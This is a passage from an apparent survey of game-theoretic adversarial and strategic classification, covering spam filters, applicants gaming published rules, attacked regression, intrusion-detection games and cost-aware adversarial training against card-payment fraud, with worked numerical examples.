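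The results were similar for malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add elements to a file but not remove them. Without an attack, the two more robust methods caught slightly fewer of these PDFs. On images of handwritten digits, the randomised filter did about as well as the Nash support vector machine at telling 1 from 3, and about as well as Invar-SVM at telling 6 from 7.

Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the spam result to the more even weights of the two robust filters. Suppose a spam message scores 3 points above the threshold. The sender has to remove only two words if the filter relies on two words worth 2 points each, but six if it relies on eight words worth half a point each. However, their randomised filter also had a cap on the average size of each weight, which they tuned for robustness, and such a cap tends to even out the weights even without noise. The experiment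 does not separate the cap's effect from the effect of the noise, and they leave open how far the robustness depends on the probability distributions.

Invar-SVM did much worse than the Nash support vector machine on later mail but better here, largely because the two tests had different attackers. Real spam senders between 1999 and 2010 did not know the filters in the experiment and had to write messages that would still sell something. The simulated attacker had access to every weight and could make changes without penalty up to a fixed limit, which is close to the kind of attacker that worst-case methods are designed for.

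## People and firms that respond to a published rule

Some learners can't keep their rules secret. Regulation sometimes requires an organisation to explain how it makes decisions about people, and a spam sender with an account at the email provider can test its messages against the filter. The learner then in effect moves first, as the Stackelberg equilibrium assumes.

### A filter that commits first

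Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, use the same kind of cost functions as in the simultaneous game but change the order of play. The provider commits to word weights w. The sender sees them and picks the altered messages x′ that minimise its own cost K(w, x′). The provider therefore wants the w that minimises

max L(w, x′), taken over all x′ that minimise K(w, x′).

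The maximum matters only when the sender has several equally good responses, in which case the provider prepares for the worst of them.

This is a *bilevel* problem, with one minimisation inside another, because the provider has to solve the sender's problem before it can evaluate a single filter. Such problems are NP-hard even when both costs and all the constraints are linear. Limits on what a message can contain add another difficulty. As a filter weight changes smoothly, the sender's best response may reach a limit, for instance when it has already removed a word completely. The provider's cost can then have a kink, which causes trouble for gradient descent.

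Brückner and Scheffer avoid the kinks by letting the features of an altered message take any value. The sender's response then has the form x′ = x + τw, as in the simultaneous game, with a single number τ describing the change to each message. An equation links τ to w, and the provider can use standard software to search for w and all the τ's together. The combined problem is not convex, so the software may find a filter that is better than similar filters but not the best overall.

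Committing first can help both the provider and the sender. Suppose a spam message has a single feature x = 2, the cost parameter for altering it is ρ = 1, and the sender's loss is the message's score. The sender's best response to the weight w is x′ = 2 − w, which gives a score of 2w − w². A provider that commits first maximises this score by choosing w = 1, and the message scores 1. In the simultaneous game, the provider takes x′ as fixed, so it prefers a larger w whenever x′ is positive. The only equilibrium is w = 2 and x′ = 0, with a score of 0. Committing lowers the provider's logistic loss from 0.69 to 0.31 and the sender's total cost from 2 to 1.5. The provider gains because it accounts for the sender making a larger change when the weight is heavier.

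Brückner and Scheffer compared three kinds of sender. The first has the logistic loss of the simultaneous game. The second has the linear loss of the example, which makes it alter all messages by the same amount, spam or not. The third wants to maximise the provider's loss. Brückner and Scheffer tested the resulting filters on later mail, using the same four collections and 20 periods as for the simultaneous game. The table shows how many times, out of 80 comparisons, each filter did significantly better or worse than the one in the column heading.

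| Filter | Ordinary support vector machine | Logistic regression | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits first, logistic sender | 69 better, 6 worse | 57 better, 5 worse | 16 better, 14 worse |
| Commits first, linear sender | 54 better, 6 worse | 48 better, 6 worse | 17 better, 33 worse |
| Commits first, worst-case sender | 50 better, 8 worse | 29 better, 0 worse | 2 better, 57 worse |

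The sender's aim made a large difference. The filters in the first and last rows use the same learner's loss, let the sender change any feature, and measure distance in the same way. Of the two, the filter that expected the sender to seek delivery did better in 48 cases and worse in 9. The order of play mattered much less, since the filter in the first row and the simultaneous one performed almost equally well.

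These rankings also depend on tuning. The 2011 experiments tuned each method within the training sample instead of on mail from a later period. In those experiments, the worst-case method Invar-SVM beat an ordinary support vector machine 64 times and lost twice. When Brückner and colleagues tested it a year later, it lost more often than it won.

### Applicants who only want acceptance

Many people who respond to a published rule have no conflict with the learner, unlike spam senders, who harm the provider when they succeed. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that pupils whose parents own more books tend to do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who knew this could fill the attic with unread books.

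Their game has two players, called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives each applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant with features x may change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and receives

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Jury publishes a rule f, and an applicant with features x can change them to x′ at a cost. Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2 to the applicant, so an applicant whom f would reject moves to the accepted x′ with the lowest cost if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise keeps x′ = x. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(x′) matches the true label of the original x, because changing the features doesn't change the label. For example, buying books doesn't make a child a better pupil. Jury has the 0-1 loss, while the applicant's payoff doesn't depend on the true label.

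Suppose a college sets a pass mark for an entrance exam. Without coaching, applicants' scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those who would score 60 or more are qualified. Coaching costs $50 a point and a place is worth $500, so an applicant will pay for up to 10 points. If the college publishes a pass mark of 60, everyone with an uncoached score above 50 gets in. If it publishes 70 to offset the coaching, only those with an uncoached score above 60 get in, and the college makes no mistakes.

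The table compares this with two other assumptions. In the last column, each applicant wants the college to make a mistake and can move up or down by 10 points.

| Published pass mark | Errors if nobody responds | Errors if applicants want a place | Errors if applicants want mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 65 | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| 70 | 10% | 0% | 20% |

The worst-case model rates the three pass marks equally because it allows for qualified applicants failing on purpose. At a pass mark of 70, for example, it counts everyone between 60 and 80 as an error. The college needs to know the applicants' motive to see that 70 is the best choice. It also needs to know their costs, since a mark of 70 wrongly excludes 10% of applicants if coaching is useless or unaffordable.

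The college's accuracy costs qualified applicants money. With a pass mark of 60, unqualified applicants who score between 50 and 60 pay an average of $250 each for coaching. If the mark is 70, qualified applicants who score between 60 and 70 pay that amount instead, when they would have paid nothing under the lower mark. Jury's payoff does not include these payments. A learner could add them to its cost function and accept a few more errors to reduce them.

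### Costs that separate into two parts

The exam has only one feature. Hardt and colleagues show that a similar solution works with any number of features if the manipulation cost is *separable*, which means that it has the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

The applicant's cost is one part that depends only on where the applicant ends up, minus another that depends only on where the applicant started. For example, a household with 50 books that wants 100 pays the price of 100 books minus the price of 50. Every applicant must also have some free option, such as staying put.

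The proof is short. An applicant x gets in if some accepted x′ costs less than 2 to reach, or in other words if

c₁(x) > s − 2, where s is the smallest value of c₂(x′) among all accepted x′.

Jury can replace any classifier, however complicated, with the rule "accept if c₂(x′) is at least s", and the same applicants will get in. To find the best s, Jury counts how many training examples each candidate value would misjudge once applicants have responded. With m training examples, m + 1 candidate values are enough.

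With enough examples, this rule comes within any chosen ε of the best accuracy Jury could achieve against applicants who respond. For ε = 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the paper's sufficient condition is about 400,000 examples, though the search is fast. The method is efficient even when the true labels follow a pattern that no fast algorithm could learn, because once applicants respond, Jury cannot use the pattern's fine detail and has only a single number to choose.

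That also limits how useful the guarantee is. Suppose the college counts volunteering as well, at $10 an hour, and the cost of a change is the total price of the new record minus that of the old one, or zero if the difference is negative. An applicant with 60 points and 50 hours has a record worth $3,500, and so does one with 70 points and no hours. The first applicant can switch to the second record for free, as if hours already worked could be sold to pay for coaching. The college can then distinguish applicants only by the total price of their records. If ability depends on exam scores alone, the best achievable accuracy may be poor, and the algorithm is guaranteed only to get close to it.

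*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) makes the same criticism of this kind of cost, that instances can move in some directions at no cost. It repeats an experiment from the original paper on a spam data set but has the instances respond to a mixture of costs that isn't separable. An ordinary classifier, which ignores the responses, was right 81% of the time when nobody responded and about 54% when they did, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A method that trained on the responses under the correct cost reached about 80% when the mixing parameter was at least 0.2.

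The problem is harder when the cost isn't separable. Any cost function on a finite set of instances is the minimum of some number k of separable ones, and Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case. But with m examples, its running time grows like mᵏ, which is 10¹⁵ for m = 1,000 and k = 5. They also prove that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard in general, even if the cost behaves like an ordinary distance and Jury knows every true label. Nearly optimal here means within a margin that shrinks as the number of possible instances grows, so the proof doesn't rule out cruder approximations.

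Applicants may also differ in what they pay. Suppose half the applicants to the college pay $50 a point and the other half, who live far from any tutor, pay $100, with scores spread evenly in both groups. The first group can gain 10 points and the second only 5. A pass mark of 70 is right for the first group but shuts out qualified applicants in the second with scores between 60 and 65. Lowering the mark to 65 fixes this but lets in unqualified applicants from the first group. The mark that minimizes the error of the worse-served group is 67.5, which misjudges 2.5% of each group. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) gives an algorithm for groups with different separable costs, provided the groups' cost functions also meet a condition on how they relate. They do, for instance, when they are built from the same two functions with a different constant for each group.

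### Instances that want different things

In Hardt and colleagues' model, everyone wants acceptance equally. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) gives each instance its own preference r, the amount it gains from the label +1. An instance with a negative r prefers −1. The paper's example is the early rules for COVID-19 tests. People who could work from home and had paid leave wanted a test, while some people on low incomes without leave feared losing their wages and preferred not to have one.

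An instance x with preference r chooses the x′ that maximises

r · [1 if x′ gets the label +1, otherwise 0] − c(x, x′).

The learner minimises the share of instances it labels wrongly. Three earlier models are special cases. If r is always 0, nobody responds and the problem is ordinary classification. If r is always 1, it is strategic classification. If r is −1 for instances whose true label is +1, and 1 for the rest, every instance benefits from being mislabelled. This pattern of preferences is the worst-case adversary, though its power is limited because no instance will make a change that costs more than 1.

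To measure how hard such a problem is to learn, Sundaram and colleagues adapt the VC dimension. The *strategic VC dimension* is the largest n for which there are n instances, each with a preference from the allowed set, that the family of classifiers can label in all 2ⁿ ways after the instances have responded. With dimension d, a number of examples proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough to come within ε of the best classifier in the family with probability 1 − δ. For the worst-case pattern of preferences, d equals the dimension that earlier researchers had defined for adversarial learning.

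Varied preferences can increase this dimension. Suppose a town issues permits at only one of four offices, and two residents each decide whether the trip is worth it.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C | Office D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the trip for resident one | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of the trip for resident two | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

If a permit is worth 2.5 to both residents, resident one gets it at A or B and resident two never does, so the town can produce only two outcomes. If it is worth 3.5 to both, resident one always gets it and resident two gets it at A or C, so there are again two outcomes. But if it is worth 2.5 to resident one and 3.5 to resident two, both get a permit at A, only resident one at B, only resident two at C, and neither at D. With these different preferences, the same four rules can label the two residents in every possible way. Sundaram and colleagues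 prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large by constructing, for any n, a problem whose strategic VC dimension is n but whose ordinary and worst-case dimensions are both 1.

Varied preferences do little or no harm to learnability in two important cases. With separable costs, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2 for any family of classifiers, as long as no one is indifferent between acceptance and rejection. If everyone wants acceptance equally, it is at most 1.

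The other case is linear classifiers with a cost that depends only on the change itself and behaves like a length. If the weights are scaled so that raising the score by one unit costs one unit, an instance with preference r can shift its score by r before the cost outweighs the benefit. It therefore gets the label +1 when w · x + b + r is at least 0. The preference acts like one more feature whose weight is fixed at 1, so the learner has no extra weight to choose. With D features, the strategic VC dimension is D + 1, the same as for ordinary linear classification.

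Sundaram and colleagues show that if each instance has its own way of measuring the cost, the dimension of linear classifiers can be infinite, even with two features and equal preferences. They place n instances close together and assign each of the 2ⁿ possible labellings its own direction on a circle. Each instance can move far only in the directions of the labellings in which it is accepted. The learner can then produce any labelling by drawing a line across its direction. This works however large n is, so no number of examples guarantees a good result for every distribution.

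The harm comes from differences in the shape of applicants' costs, such as when one applicant can easily raise exam scores and another can easily add volunteering. The earlier result covers applicants whose costs differ only in scale, because doubling an applicant's cost for every change has the same effect as halving how much that applicant wants acceptance.

Preferences also affect how long the computation takes. Suppose some linear classifier labels everyone correctly after they respond, and costs depend only on the change. Sundaram and colleagues can find such a classifier in polynomial time if everyone whose true label is −1 wants the label +1 at least as much as anyone whose true label is +1. This condition holds for a worst-case adversary and when everyone wants the label +1 equally. With arbitrary preferences, finding a classifier that fits the training data is NP-hard.

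The condition fails whenever strong applicants want the job more than weak ones do, which must be common. Suppose the job is worth 5 to strong applicants and 3 to weak ones. The employer then needs scores of at least −5 for the strong and below −3 for the weak. The fast method leaves out the constraint that the weights have a fixed length, so it may set them all to zero and give everyone a score of −4. That score meets both requirements but rejects everybody. When weak applicants want the job at least as much as strong ones, no constant score meets both requirements. Sundaram and colleagues prove more generally that in this case the method's answer can be turned into a working classifier.

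Their learner needs to know each training example's preference as well as its features and label. An employer might have years of records of who did well in the job, but would rarely know how much each applicant wanted it.

### Pushing a prediction towards a chosen number

Firms may also want to manipulate a rule that predicts a number. In *regression*, the learner's usual loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the true value. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, imagine a wine producer that automatically rates its wines from 0 to 10 using 11 chemical and other measurements. A competitor breaks into the system and alters the measurements to lower the ratings.

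With weights w, the predicted rating of wine i is w · xᵢ. The competitor wants it to be some target zᵢ, and minimises

Σ cᵢ (w · x′ᵢ − zᵢ)² + Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The number cᵢ measures how much the competitor cares about wine i relative to the cost of altering its measurements. In this example, every target is 0. A competitor who wanted the largest possible error would instead raise the rating of a bad wine, since a wine that deserves a 2 can be rated 8 points too high but only 2 points too low.

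If p is the rating without an attack, solving for the best response gives an attacked rating of

(p + c‖w‖² z) / (1 + c‖w‖²),

which is an average of the honest rating and the target. Take p = 6, z = 0 and ‖w‖² = 0.5. A competitor with c = 1 lowers the rating to 4, and one with c = 4 lowers it to 2. The producer can't cancel this by doubling its weights. That would double the honest rating to 12 but quadruple ‖w‖² to 2, and with c = 1 the attacked rating would be 12/3 = 4 again.

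The learner has a formula for the attacker's best response in this case, but not in general. Naveiro and Ríos Insua approximate the response by simulating an attacker who improves the attack in many small steps, then calculate how changing the learner's weights would alter the end result. Their backward method stores every step and works back through them, while their forward method updates the effect of each weight as it goes. The forward method needs less memory, but its running time grows with the number of values the attacker can change. The training set had 3,263 wines with 11 features each, or about 36,000 such values, so they used the backward method. Training took 132 seconds on average on a laptop processor.

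Naveiro and Ríos Insua compared the method with ridge regression, an ordinary linear method that penalises large weights, on a public data set of 4,898 white wines. When the competitor barely cared about the ratings, the two methods did equally well. As the competitor's c grew, the error of ridge regression rose, while that of the learner who had planned for the attack stayed almost constant. They show these errors in a chart but don't give exact numbers.

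In the story, the producer has found out something about the competitor's interest in each wine. In the experiment, however, every wine had the same c, and the learner knew its value. The results therefore show the benefit of anticipating a known attacker, but they can't show whether it helps to know which wines the attacker cares about most.

### Preparing for costs the learner doesn't know

A small mistake about costs can make a rule useless. Suppose the college's applicants all score between 58 and 62, and it publishes a pass mark of 70 because it believes that coaching costs $50 a point. If the real price is $40, applicants will buy up to 12.5 points to get a place, so everybody gets in. If it is $62.50, they will buy only up to 8 points, and nobody gets in. In either case, the college would do no better than if it had ignored the exam. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the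 college would misjudge only 2.5% of applicants in the first case and 2% in the second. The damage therefore depends on how many applicants are near the boundary as well as on how wrong the college's estimate of the price is.

A learner who is unsure of the cost can describe its beliefs with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible costs. Suppose the college thinks a point costs $100 with probability 80% and $25 with probability 20%, so applicants will gain either 5 or 20 points. Scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100.

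| Pass mark | Errors if a point costs $100 | Errors if a point costs $25 | Average error under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0% | 15% | 3% |
| 68 | 3% | 12% | 4.8% |
| 72.5 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

A pass mark of 65 has the lowest average error. A mark of 68 suits applicants who gain 8 points, the probability-weighted average of the two possible gains. But no applicant gains 8 points, and planning for that average gives a higher average error than using the whole prior. A cautious college that prepares for the worse of the two prices would choose 72.5. It gives up 4.5 points of average accuracy for a guarantee that holds even if its probabilities are wrong, as long as the real price is one of the two.

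Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, applied this idea to regression with an attacker who has target values. The attacker knows its own weights cᵢ exactly, while the learner has only a prior over them. In a *Bayesian equilibrium*, the learner minimises its expected cost over the prior, given what each possible attacker would do, and each possible attacker plays a best response to the learner. Großhans and colleagues found conditions under which exactly one such equilibrium exists when both players' costs are quadratic. They calculated it with a method that has no proof of convergence.

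Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, extended the result to other convex and smooth costs, which could include the logistic loss. Their main condition resembles the one in the uniqueness proof for the simultaneous spam game, except that it only has to hold on average over the prior. For any two different pairs of strategies p and q, the average of (g(p) − g(q)) · (p − q) must be positive, where g lists the slopes of both players' costs. If the costs meet this condition, which has to be checked case by case, there is at most one equilibrium. There is exactly one if the players also choose from closed, convex and bounded sets.

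Guo and colleagues also give two algorithms that provably converge to the equilibrium under similar conditions. One handles general priors, and the other handles a finite list of possible attackers. The second updates the plan for one randomly chosen attacker at a time, so a longer list doesn't make each step slower. After t steps, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium is at most proportional to 1/t.

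Their experiments used neither of these. For quadratic costs, they substituted the formula for the attacker's response into the learner's cost and minimised the average over the prior. They present this as a way of computing the equilibrium, but a learner who does this accounts for how its choice will change the attack, so it is committing first. In a simultaneous game, it would treat the attack as fixed. The two orders of play can give different answers, as they did for the single spam message that scored 1 under one and 0 under the other.

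Guo and colleagues tested four methods on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. In each of ten random splits, they used 500 emails for training and 500 for testing. They drew the attacker's weights from a normal, gamma or lognormal distribution. Their charts show lower errors for their method than for the method of Großhans and colleagues, ridge regression, and a learner who planned only for the average attacker. The last two did fairly well when the attacker's weights varied little, but badly when they varied a lot. This agrees with the formula for the wine ratings. If c is equally likely to be 0 or 8, a wine with an honest rating of 6 ends up at either 6 or 1.2, which averages 3.6. A learner who planned for the average attacker, with c = 4, would expect 2.

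In every test, the attacker's weights came from the same prior that the learner had used in training. The learner wasn't given the weights of the attacker it faced, but it had the correct probability distribution over them. A firm that has never seen its competitor's accounts would have to guess the prior as well, and these experiments don't measure how much a wrong guess would increase its loss.

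## Intrusions and payment fraud that differ in value to the attacker

The spam experiments of Brückner and colleagues gave every message the same weight, but one intruder may copy a single file while another copies a whole customer database. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) presents a game in which every possible attack has its own reward, and these rewards determine which detectors are worth considering.

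### The two payoffs

A network operator watches a visitor, who is an intruder with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise. The visitor's behaviour is a record v, such as the number of times it accessed each server. Ordinary users produce v with a known probability N(v), while an intruder chooses v. The operator's classifier flags some behaviours and lets the rest pass. The payoffs, which each player wants to be large, are

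Intruder: R(v) − D · [1 if the operator flags v, otherwise 0]

Operator: −R(v) + D · [1 if the operator flags v, otherwise 0] − ((1 − p)/p) · F · (share of ordinary users flagged)

R(v) is the reward from the attack, D is the attacker's penalty for being detected, and F is the operator's loss from a false alarm. The factor (1 − p)/p is the number of ordinary users for each intruder. The operator loses D more when it misses an attack than when it catches one.

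The intruder keeps R(v) even when the operator detects the attack. This assumption fits a malicious phone app that collects personal data and advertising money until the app store removes it. D is then the future income its owner loses. Dritsoula and colleagues say the assumption doesn't fit spam, because a blocked message earns its sender nothing. They also assume that D is the same for every attack, which rules out tax fraud, where the fine usually depends on the amount.

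### A random threshold on the attacker's reward

Suppose the operator always uses the same classifier. The intruder then picks the most rewarding attack that passes, unless a flagged one is worth more even after the penalty. The operator would like to flag that attack and stop flagging behaviours that intruders no longer use. The intruder then switches attacks, and so on. In most cases this game has no equilibrium in which both players make a fixed choice, so they have to randomise.

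Let α(v) be the probability that the intruder chooses v, and π(v) the probability that the operator flags it. The part of the operator's expected payoff that depends on π(v) is

π(v) · [D α(v) − ((1 − p)/p) F N(v)].

The operator should always flag v if the bracket is positive and never if it is negative. It is willing to flag v only some of the time when the bracket is zero, which means that

α(v) = ((1 − p)/p) · (F/D) · N(v).

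Among the attacks that the operator sometimes flags, the intruder chooses each behaviour in proportion to how common it is among ordinary users. If one is twice as common as another, the intruder chooses it twice as often.

The intruder must also be indifferent between the attacks it uses, or it would drop the worse ones. R(v) − Dπ(v) is therefore the same for all of them, and any two such attacks u and v satisfy

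π(v) − π(u) = (R(v) − R(u)) / D.

The operator flags more rewarding attacks more often. It can do this by drawing a threshold t at random and flagging every behaviour v whose reward to the attacker, R(v), is at least t. The threshold applies to this reward, not to how unusual the behaviour is or how likely it is to be an attack. If the possible rewards are r₁ < r₂ < …, most of the thresholds in use have probability (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/D, so larger jumps in reward get more probability. Dritsoula and colleagues contrast this with logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary regardless of what the attacker wants. In this game, a detector that uses several features should combine them the way the attacker's reward does.

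With m possible behaviours, there are 2ᵐ classifiers but only m + 1 distinct thresholds. For 20 behaviours, using only thresholds reduces the number of classifiers from 1,048,576 to 21. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that this restriction does not lower the operator's payoff, since every equilibrium of the full game has a counterpart that uses only thresholds and has the same attacks and payoffs. The operator can also treat all behaviours with the same reward as one.

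### A case with three attacks

Suppose an intruder can copy a few records, a moderate number or many. One visitor in five is an intruder, D = 10 and F = 5. There are four ordinary users for each intruder, so flagging every ordinary user would give the operator a loss of 4 × 5 = 20 per intruder.

| Records copied | Reward | Share of ordinary users | Operator flags it | Intruder chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
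| Few | 2 | 70% | never | 40% of the time |
| Some | 5 | 20% | 30% of the time | 40% of the time |
| Many | 9 | 10% | 70% of the time | 20% of the time |

The operator sets the threshold at 5 with probability 0.3 and at 9 with probability 0.4, and otherwise flags nobody. Every attack then earns the intruder 2, since 5 − 3 = 2 and 9 − 7 = 2. The intruder copies some or many records twice as often as ordinary users do, which makes the operator indifferent about flagging visitors who copy that much. Flagging visitors who copy a few records would gain the operator 4 and lose it 14.

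The operator's payoff is −2 for the attack and −2.6 for false alarms, a total of −4.6. The best fixed classifier flags everyone who copies many records and nobody else. If the intruder knew this, it would copy only some records, and the operator would get −5 − 2 = −7.

The operator lets the largest attack pass 30% of the time because if it always flagged people who copy many records, intruders would stop copying so many and every alarm would be false.

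Each player's mixture depends on the other player's payoff. The flagging rates depend on the intruder's rewards and penalty, so changing the false-alarm cost between 2.5 and about 8.3 changes only the intruder's mixture. The operator therefore needs to know the intruder's costs more precisely than its own.

If all three attacks were worth 5, the intruder could imitate ordinary users perfectly. The operator would then gain 10 · N(v) and lose 20 · N(v) by flagging any behaviour v, so it would do best to flag nobody. Because the rewards differ, the intruder departs from ordinary behaviour, which makes flagging worthwhile.

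The game is general-sum, because false alarms hurt the operator without helping the intruder. But the operator's loss from false alarms doesn't depend on which attack the intruder chooses, so adding it to the intruder's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the intruder's best responses. Dritsoula and colleagues use this zero-sum game to find all the equilibria by linear programming. Because the converted game is zero-sum, the operator's equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy. In the example, it guarantees −4.6 even against an intruder who attacks at random or follows a badly tuned script.

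That guarantee holds only if the operator's harm equals the intruder's reward. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that a different harm would not change the equilibrium, because the harm is done whether or not the operator flags the visitor. Suppose that copying some records earns the intruder 5 but does 50 in harm to the operator. At equilibrium, the operator still flags this copying only 30% of the time. A minimax operator would always flag it, in case the intruder wants to do damage.

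Dritsoula and colleagues also used the game to test whether an extra feature is worth collecting. Their simulated intruder could access a valuable server up to twice while scanning the network for other targets, and the more productive way of scanning left more failed connections. When the operator secretly began counting failed connections, its payoff rose. Most of this benefit disappeared once the intruder knew about the new feature and both players had adapted. An operator who uses past attacks to estimate the value of a new feature may therefore overestimate it.

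### Attackers seen through many observations

The operator in this game judges each visitor on a single record. In image forensics or biometrics, a defender may collect many measurements from one source before deciding whether it is genuine. Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, study this case. A genuine source produces readings from a known distribution P. An attacker picks a distribution Q from an allowed set at a cost c(Q), and the source then produces n independent readings from it. The defender sees all n readings and makes one decision. The payoffs are

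Attacker: Pr(missed) − c(Q)

Defender: −[Pr(missed) + γ · Pr(false alarm)]

Escaping detection is worth 1 to the attacker. The number γ reflects how common attacks are and how the defender weighs the two kinds of error. Only the attacker bears the cost c(Q), which depends on the distribution Q and not on the particular readings drawn from it.

If the defender knew Q, this would be a textbook problem. The best test compares how probable the readings are under Q and under P, and its error shrinks roughly like e^(−rn), where

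r = −min ln Σ P(i)^(1−λ) Q(i)^λ, over all λ between 0 and 1.

The sum is over the possible readings, and r is larger when the two distributions are easier to tell apart. Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that, under certain conditions, the equilibrium error shrinks at the rate for P against Q*, the distribution that costs the attacker least.

The main step compares two options. The attacker can always choose Q* and get at least −c(Q*), while another distribution Q gives Pr(missed) − c(Q). It will therefore use Q only if

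c(Q) − c(Q*) ≤ Pr(missed when it uses Q).

As readings accumulate, the right-hand side goes to zero, so the attacker has to move ever closer to Q*. The rate depends on which distribution has the lowest cost but not on how much more the others cost, so doubling every cost would leave it unchanged.

One condition is that a single distribution has the lowest cost to the attacker. Another is that every allowed distribution is closer to Q* than to P in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Otherwise a defender who tests for Q* may mistake another attack for a genuine source. Yasodharan and Loiseau give an example with readings of 0 or 1, where a genuine source produces a 1 half the time. The attacker chooses a frequency between 0.6 and 0.9, at a cost of 3 times that frequency's distance from 0.9. A test against 0.9 treats frequencies below about 0.73 as genuine.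 Moving to 0.6 has a cost of 0.9, which is less than the 1 the attacker gains by escaping detection.

In the simulation, the error shrank at a rate of about 0.032, instead of the 0.111 that the formula gives for 0.9. If all the frequencies were free, the game would be the classical minimax test, the attacker would choose 0.6, and the rate would be about 0.005. The last column gives the approximate number of readings needed to reduce the error by a factor of 100.

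| Cost of moving away from 0.9 | Rate | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Too high to be worthwhile | 0.111 | 41 |
| 3 times the distance | 0.032 | 144 |
| Nothing | 0.005 | 900 |

The size of the cost matters here because the attacker can bear the cost of moving to where the test fails. Against the attacker in the middle row, a defender who assumed that the attacker could move at no cost would collect about six times as many readings as it needs, while one who assumed that the attacker would stay at 0.9 would collect less than a third of what it needs.

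### A separate budget for each payment

A bank usually has to decide on a card payment immediately. It sees one row of a table, with entries such as the amount, the card type and the device. Research on images limits an attacker to changes that people would not notice, but that limit means little when the change is from an Android phone to an iPhone. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) propose setting the limit in money instead.

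Let g(x) be the gain from getting instance x past the detector and c(x, x′) the cost of changing x into x′. The attacker goes ahead only if the profit g(x) − c(x, x′) is at least some margin τ. If the changes don't affect the gain, this is the same as a budget of

ε(x) = g(x) − τ

for changing x. The spam sender of Dalvi and colleagues had the same budget for every message, whereas here the budget varies with the gain.

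For card payments, Kireev and colleagues treat the payment amount as the attacker's gain. They assume that faking the device type costs $0.10, a new email domain $0.20 and a new card $20. With a margin of zero, a fraudster making a $15 payment can afford to change the device and the email domain but not the card, while one making a $200 payment can afford all three changes, which cost $20.30. If the bank instead assumed the same attack budget for every payment, a budget of $10 would leave the $200 payment open to an attack with a new card, and a budget of $30 would guard the $15 payment against an attack that would lose the fraudster money.

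In a data set of loan applications, the cost also depends on where the applicant starts. Applicants in the United States can raise a credit score by paying somebody with a good record to share an account with them. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and closes half the gap to the maximum score of 1. Raising a score from x to x′ then costs

10,000 · log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)).

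Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. The cost is therefore not proportional to the difference between the two scores.

### Training against attackers with different budgets

The defence is a form of adversarial training, in which the learner repeatedly alters its training examples to make the model fail and then trains on the altered versions. The learner looks for the model f that minimises

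Σ max ℓ(f(x′), y), where the maximum is over all x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ max{0, g(x) − τ}.

The gain sets the modelled attacker's budget. Within that budget, the attacker is still the worst-case adversary, who maximises the learner's loss. The learner's loss function doesn't include the gain.

An exact search for the best alteration of a table row is slow, so Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search that changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that moves the detector's score furthest per dollar. The attacks it found cost 1.8 times the minimum on average, with a median equal to the minimum. But the search needs thousands of model evaluations for each example, too many to repeat throughout training.

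For training they therefore relax the problem in these steps.

1. They turn each category into a list of zeros with a single one. With four card types, for example, the second type becomes (0, 1, 0, 0).
2. They allow fractional changes at a proportional price, based on the lowest-priced change to that feature. Moving halfway from one card type to another costs $10.
3. They move the example a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most steeply. If the total cost exceeds the budget, they replace the example with the nearest one that the attacker can afford.
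4. They repeat the third step 20 times and train the model on the result.

The relaxed cost is never more than the real one, so every real attack within the budget remains available. The relaxation also allows attacks that nobody could carry out, such as one that uses half a new card. It therefore overestimates what the attacker can do, which is cautious but may reduce accuracy.

### What the defence achieved

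Kireev and colleagues used three public data sets: about 3,400 Twitter accounts (some run by bots), about 600,000 card payments, and about 300,000 home loan applications. They compared each defence with an ordinary model that has no defence and with a simple model that ignores every feature the attacker can change, so no attack of the assumed kind can affect it. A useful defence has to be more robust than the ordinary model and more accurate than the one that ignores those features.

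| Accuracy | Bot accounts | Card payments | Home loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 77.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| Model without alterable features | 77.3% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Guessing | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

On the bot accounts, a model that ignores the alterable features performs almost as well as one that uses them, so there was no reason to test anything more elaborate. With $1,000 to spend on each account, the attacker succeeded against undefended models in 80% of cases, averaged over three types of model. When each attack also had to pay for itself, with the gain set at a dollar for each of the account's followers, the figure fell to 22%. Counting every success within the $1,000 budget therefore overstated the number of profitable attacks almost fourfold.

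Attacks on card payments succeeded 45% of the time with a budget of $10, 57% with $30, and 56% when each attack had to break even. The last two rates are presumably close because most payments are worth more than the $20.30 it costs to change all three features. Successful attacks with a fixed budget earned about $10 to $125 on average, depending on the model.

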